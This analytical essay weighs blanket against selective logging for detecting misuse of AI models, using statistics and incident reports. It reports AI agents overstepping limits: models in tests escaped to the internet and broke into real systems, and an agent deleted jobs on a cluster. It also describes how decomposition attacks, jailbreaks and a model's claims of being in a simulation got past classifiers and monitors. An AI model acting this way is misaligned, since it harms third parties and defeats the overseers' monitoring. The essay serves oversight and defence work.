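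Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this overlap by running 800 attack prompts past seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Four of the seven blocked only 0, 0, 7 and 30 prompts. The one that blocked 30 was a probe that normally separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well. The guard model blocked 786. A provider that used any of the four weak safeguards to choose what to store would have lost nearly all the attacks, while running the guard model over a full log would have found nearly all of them.

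That is the best case for a second classifier, but it did not fully hold up. When the researchers used a different automated attacker with one thirtieth of the search budget, attacks succeeded against the guard 19% of the time, up from 3%. Testing safeguards separately also made the combination look better than it was. Based on separate tests of the six safeguards other than the guard, the researchers would have expected attacks to succeed against all six together 47% of the time, but the measured rate was 57%.

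Two classifiers can miss the same harmful requests even if they have nothing in common internally, because some requests are hard for both. Suppose half of harmful requests are plain and half are evasive, and each classifier misses 5% of the plain ones and 80% of the evasive ones. If their errors are independent within each half, both classifiers miss 32% of harmful requests overall. Someone who knew only each classifier's average miss rate of 42.5% and assumed independence would predict 18%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar effect when they attacked each safeguard separately. Among the six safeguards other than the guard, 71% of the association between failures disappeared once the researchers accounted for how easily the unprotected model would help with each harmful task.

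For larger and newer systems, Cunningham and colleagues compared how a probe and two separate classifiers scored recorded attacks. The probe and a classifier agreed less about which attacks looked most harmful than the two classifiers did, although all three had been trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This suggests that a provider should choose a second classifier that works differently from the first, rather than just a larger model of the same type.

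Using another company's language model may add less variety than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable, after allowing for accuracy. The 60% figure doesn't apply to misuse classifiers with only two possible verdicts, because two such classifiers always agree when both are wrong. The relevant measure is how often both are wrong, and although these studies suggest that the classifiers' errors would overlap, they don't estimate how much.

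The Vicuna experiment leaves out one advantage of an offline classifier, which is that attackers have a harder time adjusting to it. They can adjust to the real-time classifier because they see which requests it blocks. An offline classifier gives them no immediate response, so they have much less to learn from, though they would eventually learn something from a ban.

The later classifier may also detect a technique that the first one missed. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic judged the capability routine, since weaker models could do the same, but it retrained the classifier and now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new version also flags more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government restricted access to it over the report. A 30-day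 blanket log could therefore have covered every earlier use of the technique, while a selective log would have lacked the requests that the old classifier let through.

In SecurityWeek, Kovacs described a similar check after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that the model had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general public information. It then reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content. Such a finding is much stronger evidence if the review includes unflagged traffic.

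Sometimes users don't need to evade the classifier because it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the chats had run without the filters for eleven months before Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026. A log that recorded only what those filters flagged would contain nothing from the affected chats, but a provider that had kept the text could still scan whatever remained within its retention window.

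## What shows up only across many requests or in hindsight?

Some misuse gets past a first-stage classifier that makes no mistake, because each request is harmless by itself and only the combination is dangerous. Other requests look suspicious only to someone who knows a fact that came out later, such as the address of a server the attacker used. Providers can look for the first kind of misuse by analyzing requests in combination, and for the second by searching old requests. Both methods usually depend on records of requests that nobody flagged at the time.

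### Harmless requests that add up to an attack

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Many system administrators ask each of these questions for good reasons.

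Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are ten times as likely as other users to ask each of five such questions. One question raises the odds that the account belongs to an attacker to about one in 10,000, which is too low to justify a flag. If the questions are independent, all five multiply the odds by 100,000, and the account is about as likely to belong to an attacker as not.

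A selective log would usually miss this combination. If each question had a 10% chance of being flagged, which is high for a harmless-looking question, the log would contain two or more of the five only 8% of the time.

The independence assumption is optimistic. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a security tester who is as likely as an attacker to ask all five questions, there are 100 testers for every attacker, and only about 1% of the accounts that ask all five belong to attackers. Joining requests is therefore a good way to find people who work on break-ins, but distinguishing attackers from testers takes more context, such as whether the target's owner gave permission.

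In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Chen and colleagues split harmful tasks into harmless-looking steps. These attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. A small, carefully prompted model that reassessed all the steps so far whenever a new one arrived stopped 93% of the attacks.

That monitor would not necessarily need a log, because it follows one continuing task. Storage matters more when the user starts a new session or switches accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown and colleagues, 2025) examined this harder case, in which an attacker splits a task across independent queries. It found that this helped attackers, and it recommended defenses that retain information from earlier queries.

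Real attackers also split up their work. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an Iranian actor who used Claude to build phishing pages and spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the actor broke the projects into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

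A provider could try to catch this without keeping any text, by updating a risk score for each account after every request and then discarding the request. Anthropic argues that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, but its argument addresses systems that analyze each interaction separately and retain nothing. A running score keeps some information, and it might work well for a known pattern such as the five questions. It would not help with a pattern that investigators discovered later, and a reviewer looking into an account with an alarming score would have no requests to read.

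### Offline analysis, step by step

The invented provider from earlier sections stores 3 billion requests in 30 days. Comparing every pair would take about 4.5 billion billion comparisons, so offline analysis starts by reducing the amount of data.

1. Software summarizes each session or turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sessions about similar things get similar numbers. The thief's session might become "wrote a script that tries many passwords on a login page".
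2. Software groups the sessions, either by account or by similarity. The password script might join other sessions about login pages.
3. Software or an investigator links accounts that seem to belong together, for example because they share a payment card, a network address or an unusual block of instructions.
4. A model reads the summaries in a group together and scores the group as a whole. It can also compare the group with normal use.
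5. Reviewers open the original requests in the highest-scoring groups, if the access rules allow it, and decide what to do.

Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, was an early public system of this kind. It used Claude to extract the topic and other features of each conversation, grouped the conversations by their embeddings, and then had Claude describe each group. Its main purpose was to show analysts how people used Claude without making them read individual chats. But it also uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, even though no single conversation had broken the rules. To protect privacy, Clio hid groups that were too small, which makes sense for studying ordinary use but makes it harder to find a single person misusing the model.

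Newer systems, such as the hierarchical summarization described earlier, are designed more directly to detect misuse. Anthropic's scheme for logs that customers store themselves analyzes a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials.

Linking accounts is probably the hardest step to get right. In Anthropic's September report, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts. The repeated format would help link those accounts. But another account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, including a virologist who used it to draft a grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. Treating that account as one person would have mixed the virologist's requests with the other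 customers'.

Stolen credentials create a different problem because the account belongs to an innocent customer. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys (the codes that give a customer's software access to the model) and mixed the campaign's traffic with the owners'. To notice the intruder, a provider needs to know what the owner's normal traffic looks like, and nearly all of that traffic is harmless and unflagged.

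ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, relates that Anthropic caught several attacks of this kind only by looking across many requests over time. This is the most direct evidence that joining requests catches real attacks that single-request checks miss. It would be stronger with a count of the attacks, and with some indication of whether any of the requests had already been flagged.

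### What did investigators need in real cases?

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it had detected in mid-September. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Some of the break-ins succeeded.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the operators posed as employees of security firms and gave Claude pieces of the attack that looked like routine technical work. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but the report does not establish whether flagged requests alone would have been enough to reveal the campaign. A long run of individual flags could have revealed it, or software could have found a pattern among requests that were not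 flagged. Anthropic added new ways to flag such attacks afterward, so the existing classifiers had presumably missed a good deal.

The role of grouping is clearer in the large-scale copying of Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic forbids competitors to do this with Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce.

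By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Many of the requests were for ordinary programming work. Their common origin showed in a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning, and in account details such as disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even correctly linking accounts did not show that all their requests came from one customer.

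A provider might not need to store much text to detect distillation. Account details can reveal a network of fake customers, and a classifier can flag the fixed prompt once investigators know it. But they first have to notice the repetition, which is easier in a full log. The report does not separate what Anthropic learned from flagged requests, unflagged requests and account data.

The September report covers many other operations, and in some of them the first sign is known.

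| Case | First sign | Would flagged requests alone have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to make chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Biology classifier blocked a request | Yes to open the case, probably not to map the network behind it |
| Bird flu research on Claude's weakest models | Not stated | Probably not, since the researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks on less protected models |
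| Redesign of toxins for a national program | Not stated; the ban was for evading regional restrictions | Not if the biology classifier had been the only source of flags, because it let most of the work through |
| Pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from an outside research group | Not stated |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Not stated |
| Dating apps with AI personas posing as people | Not stated | Probably not, because no single exchange showed the deception |

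In the chikungunya case, the blocked request led Anthropic to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content. But its developers built it with Claude through other accounts, and Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models. The developers described this to Claude as a fix for excessive refusals. A biology classifier would have had little reason to flag these programming requests, even though they showed what the platform was for.

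The dating apps were a larger operation, in which more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Many of those people believed they were talking to humans. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but kept answering, so a classifier that read the reasoning might have caught a few of them.

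Tips are less decisive evidence for blanket logging than they may seem. The radio operation produced content every day, so even a provider with no old requests could start recording the suspected account after the tip and learn within days what the account was being used for. But it would need the old traffic to find out when the operation began, how much it had produced and who else had taken part.

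Anthropic also describes reviewing 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses. Limiting the search to those institutions raises the base rate, which makes the search far more practical than looking for dangerous biology in everyone's traffic.

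### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the contractor chats mentioned earlier ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026 on the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

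The contractors worked for outside vendors, which Anthropic relied on to vet them. The Next Web reported that Anthropic admitted a malicious person could probably have been hired before April 2026. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. On these platforms, it turned off blocking and stopped the recording of classifier flags that would have prompted a review. Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 had listed real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate defenses, but this setting affected both.

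Anthropic's review used retained transcripts, according to ai.rud.is. If the company had kept only flagged exchanges, it would have had nothing to review. Companies collect such conversations to improve their models, so these records probably existed for training rather than for finding misuse.

The company had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message a person sent during the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations covered knowledge that could serve good or bad purposes.

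This is reassuring, but the review had gaps. For example, the scan was very selective, and the published accounts of the review don't report its recall. The scan flagged only about one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges, while a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have flagged about 133,000 exchanges in total.

The red-teaming transcripts are a bigger worry, because Anthropic thought a red-teaming job was a likely way for a malicious person to get access. Staff left most of the 378 marked red-teaming transcripts unread. If the 30 transcripts they read came from that group, and 18 of the 378 were real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 18 about 22% of the time.

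Anthropic was also reassured that most conversations were short, since meaningful help with a biological weapon would probably take repeated interaction over weeks. Short conversations are weaker evidence if the same person had many of them. To rule that out, the review would have had to link each contractor's conversations, and neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is mentions such a step.

### What stored test runs revealed

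Another discovery in 2026 came from Anthropic's own tests and concerned its models' behavior rather than misuse by customers. It is still a useful example of retrospective search because Anthropic published both the first result and a correction.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own stored tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems.

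In the tests, Claude had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations before it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

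Anthropic (2026) later explained that the AI agent it used for the first search had missed some of the relevant transcripts. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A provider could search customer traffic in similar stages, first filtering by the new sign instead of the original classifier's score.

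Anthropic had the transcripts but did not discover the incidents promptly. In a letter to the company, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) raised the same point against Anthropic's claim that its automated monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models.

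Limited monitoring helps explain the delay. ai.rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in one category of internal traffic, and that the company's offline monitor examined only 0.2% of that category. Sampling individual requests at that rate also breaks up sequences. In a run of 500 requests, the monitor would examine one on average, and that request might show nothing wrong.

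The stored runs let researchers reexamine the incidents as well as count them. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, largely because Claude kept stating that it was in a simulation. Researchers later restarted the models from points within the transcripts, changed the evidence and watched what the models did next. They concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. They could not have run this experiment from a log of only the final harmful actions.

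A monitor that reads the full text can also be misled. Anthropic tested new offline monitors that examine a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident with the malicious package. They too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

In a separate accident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't check because it has no monitoring record.

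### How long does a log have to last?

Retrospective search works only if the provider has not yet deleted the relevant requests. Suppose a campaign sends requests at a steady rate for L days, and that the provider discovers it d days after the last one. With a retention window of W days, the share of the campaign still on file is:

share = min(L, W − d) / L, or zero if d is at least W

A 30-day log contains only the most recent third of a 90-day campaign that is still running when someone discovers it. If the campaign ended a month or more before discovery, the log contains none of it.

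The real cases vary a lot. The figures below show what would have remained if Anthropic had kept the records for only 30 days. The figures for the contractors assume that traffic was steady and that the company discovered the gap as it ended.

| Records | Age of the oldest relevant record at discovery | What a 30-day log would have contained |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor exchanges | About 11 months | About 12 million of 133 million |
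| Earliest test incident in the first review | About 3 months | Nothing |
| Test incident from January | About 7 months | Nothing |

These failures all happened inside one company, and misuse by customers may take a shorter or longer time to surface. Intruders in company networks can also stay hidden for a long time, and banks sometimes have to re-examine old transactions.

The retention window only has to last until something makes investigators suspicious enough to preserve the evidence, even if they don't yet understand the whole case. Anthropic's 30-day rule exempts data that its automated safety systems have flagged or that the law requires it to keep. Offline analysis that flags part of a campaign in the third week can therefore preserve that part for a much longer investigation, though the unflagged requests around it may still be deleted.

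A provider can also keep a selective log for longer than a blanket one, because it is much smaller. The invented provider's strict classifier flags about 100,000 requests a day, so two years of flagged requests come to 73 million, compared with 3 billion for 30 days of all requests. If a hacked company takes three months to report the password thief, only the two-year selective log could still help, and only if the classifier flagged something else the thief sent.

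Lengthening the blanket window to 90 days would increase the provider's log to 9 billion requests. When Anthropic began its review on July 23, a 90-day log would have reached back to April 24. It would have missed the January incident, and it would have included the April one only if that happened on or after April 24.

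## How can a provider measure what its classifier misses?

A provider can measure a classifier's precision from a selective log but not its recall, because the log omits the harmful requests the classifier missed. In the running example, recall calculated from the log alone would be 9.5 harmful requests caught out of 9.5, or 100%. It would still be 100% if users learned to evade the classifier and true recall fell to 20%.

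### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive check. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only if a man has a high blood level of a protein called PSA, so they seldom learn about cancers in men with low levels.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through a hypothetical example of a standard correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Biopsies of 75 of those 100 patients find cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 also have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But the 40 patients represent all 400 with normal scans, so the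 scan probably missed about 50 cancers. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 caught. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction is possible only because some patients with normal scans had a biopsy, and it is unreliable when those biopsies find few missed cancers. The corrected recall would be 77% with two missed cancers among the 40, 87% with one, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers point to a real PSA study whose data implied no missed cancers among men under 60 with the lowest PSA levels. Using a trial that biopsied men regardless of PSA level, they estimated that there might have been well over 100.

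Computer scientists call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) by Lakkaraju and colleagues. In their bail example, a court only finds out whether a defendant would skip a hearing if the judge releases them, so the records are a poor test of a program meant to improve on the judge. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

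The court can't find out whether a defendant it jailed would have skipped the hearing, but an AI provider that keeps unflagged requests can have someone label them later.

### When the classifier trains on its own flags

Missing labels also affect the next version of the classifier. Suppose the provider retrains every month on requests that reviewers have labeled, all of which the previous version flagged. The training data contain blatant requests for password crackers and plenty of false alarms, but nothing like the thief's script that scored 0.4. The new version gets better at sorting the kinds of requests that the old one flagged, but may learn nothing about the kinds that the old one passed.

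*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proved that such a blind spot can be permanent. It studied a common family of statistical models that learn the true answer only for cases they select. In the proof, a tenth of cases belong to a type that shares no features with the rest and should be selected, though only by a narrow margin. Random noise in the early data can push the model's estimate for this type just below the cutoff. The model then stops selecting those cases, so it never gets the data that would correct the error.

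*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulated an insurer that always investigated the claim it thought most likely to be fraudulent. Over 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, the insurer kept picking the same kind of claim, and its estimates settled on wrong values. When it chose claims at random, giving likelier frauds a higher chance of being picked, its estimates settled on the true values.

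Outside information helps a provider measure what its classifier misses, but perhaps not enough. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modeled a police force that sends patrols wherever its records show the most crime. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% to another, and the records contain only what patrols find, the model ends up sending every patrol to the second area. Adding crimes reported by residents weakens this feedback loop but doesn't remove it.

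This evidence comes from proofs and simulations, not from measurements of a deployed misuse classifier. Jiang and colleagues also cite a contrary result, a spam-filtering study in which simple retraining of this kind beat a method that randomly checked some of the other messages. A provider can also train on more than its own flags. Anthropic trains its weapons classifiers on synthetic examples, which can include misuse that nobody has flagged. I expect the loop to last longest for techniques that appear in neither the flags nor the synthetic examples.

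A provider makes the problem of missed requests worse if it trains its classifier on unflagged requests as harmless examples. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats unconfirmed cases as unlabeled rather than clean. If p is the probability of fraud and η is the share of frauds that escape confirmation, the probability that a case is a confirmed fraud is (1 − η)p. That one number can't determine both unknowns. A provider that finds 9.5 harmful requests a day could be missing 5% of 10 or 81% of 50. The paper estimates η by assuming, among other things, that every fraud is equally likely to escape confirmation. Users who reword their requests to avoid a classifier break that assumption.

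### Random samples and the rule of three

The most direct method is to have reviewers label a random sample of unflagged requests. If a share p of all unflagged requests is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n includes no harmful ones is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if reviewers find no harmful requests in the sample, the provider can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

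The running example's classifier misses 0.5 harmful requests a day among 99.9 million unflagged ones, or 5 in a billion. To lower the upper bound to that rate, reviewers would have to examine about 600 million unflagged requests, or six days of traffic, and find no harmful ones. The table shows that smaller samples would establish little. It treats the number of harmful requests caught each day, 9.5, as known.

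| Unflagged requests examined, none harmful | Upper bound on harmful requests missed per day | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 300 | 3% |
| 10 million | 30 | 24% |
| 100 million | 3 | 76% |
| 600 million | 0.5 | 95% |

Even the result in the last row depends on luck, because if the classifier misses 5 in a billion, a sample of 600 million contains three harmful requests on average and has only a 5% chance of containing none.

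Small samples are still enough to find common failures. If a fault lets through fraud at a rate of one request in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one case. A provider that keeps a random 1% of unflagged traffic would collect 30,000 requests in under an hour, but would need about 600 days to collect 600 million.

*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) states that, in general, the random sample needed to estimate recall within a given margin of error grows in inverse proportion to the base rate. Accuracy, the share of all requests classified correctly, is much easier to measure. About 3,800 random requests would be enough to estimate the classifier's 99.9% accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point. But the classifier would also be 99.9% accurate if it missed every harmful request, so accuracy is nearly useless for measuring what it misses.

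### Sampling more where misses are likely

Reviewers can find more misses by using stratified sampling. They divide the unflagged requests into groups, called strata, and sample more heavily from those where they expect misses. The groups might be requests that scored just below the threshold, questions about a risky subject, or traffic from new accounts. To estimate the total number of misses, reviewers weight each harmful request they find by the reciprocal of its chance of selection. Without this weighting, the heavily sampled groups would distort the total.

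Suppose a provider is looking for fraud among a million unflagged requests, of which 10,000 scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read 1,000 from that group and 1,000 from the other 990,000.

| Group | Requests | Read | Harmful found | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| All lower scores | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 | 990 |

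The weighted estimate is 1,190 missed requests. Without the weights, finding 21 harmful requests in a sample of 2,000 would suggest 10,500 missed requests in the million. If the classifier also caught 1,800 harmful requests, its estimated recall is 60%. But if the sample had not included the single harmful request from the low-scoring group, the estimate would have been 90%. The method is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many samples, but the estimate from any one sample can be far off.

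Social media companies already use methods like this. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It makes an item's chance of selection roughly proportional to its number of views times a risk score, with a small minimum so that every item can be selected. Samples chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. In simulations, a worse risk score made the estimates less precise but not biased. Relying too heavily on the score also reduced precision. Raising it to the fourth power made the uncertainty interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

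Other studies support the claim that stratified sampling makes recall estimates more precise. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated a check on software that finds paragraphs about wages in notes from meetings with companies. Stratified sampling cut the reported spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, used the method to estimate recall for part of Reddit. An EU rule requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, and they argue that this term should mean precision and recall.

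For the rarest harms, stratification helps with only part of the problem. In the running example, searching the requests that scored between the strict and loose thresholds would find 0.4 of the 0.5 harmful requests missed each day. The other 0.1 is spread over 99 million low-scoring requests, a rate of about one in a billion. By the rule of three, the provider would have to check 3 billion requests, the whole 30-day blanket log, and find none harmful to show that the rate is no higher than that.

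Requests that evade the classifier also get low scores. A provider worried about evasion should therefore stratify by something other than the first-stage classifier's score, such as the account's history or the score from a second classifier that works differently. The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the strata are poorly chosen.

### Who labels the sample?

Blanket logging gives reviewers requests to sample, but it doesn't label which ones are misuse. People would need 10 million hours to read 600 million requests at one minute each, so software, which makes mistakes, would have to do nearly all of the labeling.

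Dobi and colleagues give the arithmetic. If θ is the true harmful share, r is the labeler's recall and f is its false-positive rate, the measured share is:

measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If f, the share of harmless requests that the labeling software marks as harmful, is one in 1,000, the software would mark about 600,000 harmless requests in the provider's sample of 600 million, along with at most three harmful ones on average. People could check all the marked requests in about 10,000 hours, which is expensive but possible. They still wouldn't see the harmful requests that the software missed. If it misses half of the harmful requests, the upper bound from a sample in which reviewers find none doubles.

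Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction that subtracts f from the measured share and divides the result by r − f. The correction doesn't work for harms this rare, because f is about 200,000 times as large as the share the provider wants to measure, so even a tiny error in f can be larger than that share. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports, warns that the corrected count can become meaningless even at a prevalence of about one in 1,000.

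That study weighted its sample properly but drew it only from reports that an earlier search had picked out, so its error rates apply only to those reports. Similarly, a provider that samples only what its first-stage classifier escalated can measure the second stage's misses but not the first's.

Labeling single requests also misses attacks that users split into harmless-looking steps. The provider would have to sample accounts or groups of sessions to measure how often those attacks get through, which means reading far more text per case.

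### Planted tests, red teams, tips and forecasts

Sampling is laborious for rare harms, so a provider also needs evidence that takes less work to gather. It can plant harmful requests written by its own staff in live traffic and count how many the classifier flags. The provider knows the labels in advance and doesn't need a blanket log. If the classifier flags 285 of 300 planted requests, its recall on requests like those is probably between 92% and 97%.

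Planted tests are particularly good at revealing when monitoring isn't working. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without biology classifiers for eleven months, and one planted request a day there would probably have exposed the gap almost immediately. Planted tests are much worse at revealing changes in user behavior. If users switch to new wording but the test cases keep the old, the tests will still pass.

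Pinterest's closest equivalent is a "gold set" of expert-labeled items, used as a test that its labeling software must pass before launch and at intervals afterward. Dobi and colleagues warn that test items chosen for convenience can misstate the error rates on real traffic, where harder cases may be more or less common. They therefore also send people a random subsample of the items sampled each day.

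Red-teamers adapt when their attacks fail, so they can uncover weaknesses that a fixed set of tests would miss. One successful attack proves that a gap exists, but the success rate doesn't estimate recall, because red-teamers don't send the same mix of requests as real attackers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a deliberate search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

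A provider can roughly estimate its classifier's recall using tips from victims, researchers or other companies, which come from outside its own detection system. If 20 tips lead to harmful requests and the classifier had flagged 12 of them, the estimate is 60%. This assumes the classifier is equally likely to catch misuse that outsiders notice and misuse that they don't. Victims of phishing may complain, but there may be nobody to report someone quietly researching a pathogen. At Pinterest, confirmed user reports were only weakly correlated with the measured prevalence of violations.

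Researchers use statistical forecasting to try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Jones and colleagues measured each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a particular harmful answer to it. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses may have a small chance of producing that answer. They turned each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and looked at the ten highest-scoring prompts. In this range, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They extended that line to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce the harmful answer.

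One study used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. It tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as it started with, and only when both sets came from the same source. The attackers in these tests did not adapt. The method also forecasts the model's answers rather than the classifier's misses. A provider could try the same method to forecast how likely a harmful request is to score below the threshold, but it would first need a collection of harmful requests that resembles what real users send.

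## What do security teams' logging choices show?

Network security teams had to decide what to record long before AI models existed, and researchers have measured how much information teams lose under different logging policies. They have studied keeping only alerts, keeping everything, and several policies in between.

### Four kinds of network record

Data crosses a network in packets, small chunks that each carry addresses and usually some content. A connection, such as a visit to a web page, can take from one packet to millions. The table shows what four logging policies would produce at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which had about 10,000 computers. Most of the figures come from *Enriching Network Security Analysis with Time Travel* (Maier, Sommer and colleagues, 2008).

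| What the team keeps | Contents | Volume in two weeks | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | Events that matched a detector's rules | 66,000 alerts | Responding to known kinds of attack |
| Connection summaries | Who contacted whom, when, and how much data moved | 218 million summaries, or about 22 GB at 100 bytes each | Tracing an intruder's movements |
| One packet in 1,000 | A random fraction of the traffic | About 23 GB | Measuring traffic and spotting floods |
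| Full packet capture | Everything, including content | 22.7 TB | Working out exactly what happened |

The figure of 100 bytes per summary is an assumption, the sampled volume was calculated as a thousandth of the full volume, and the summaries come from a different fortnight from the rest of the data. Even so, the summaries and the sample (the two middle rows) would take up roughly the same space. The summaries cover every connection but leave out the content, which the sample includes for a minority of connections.

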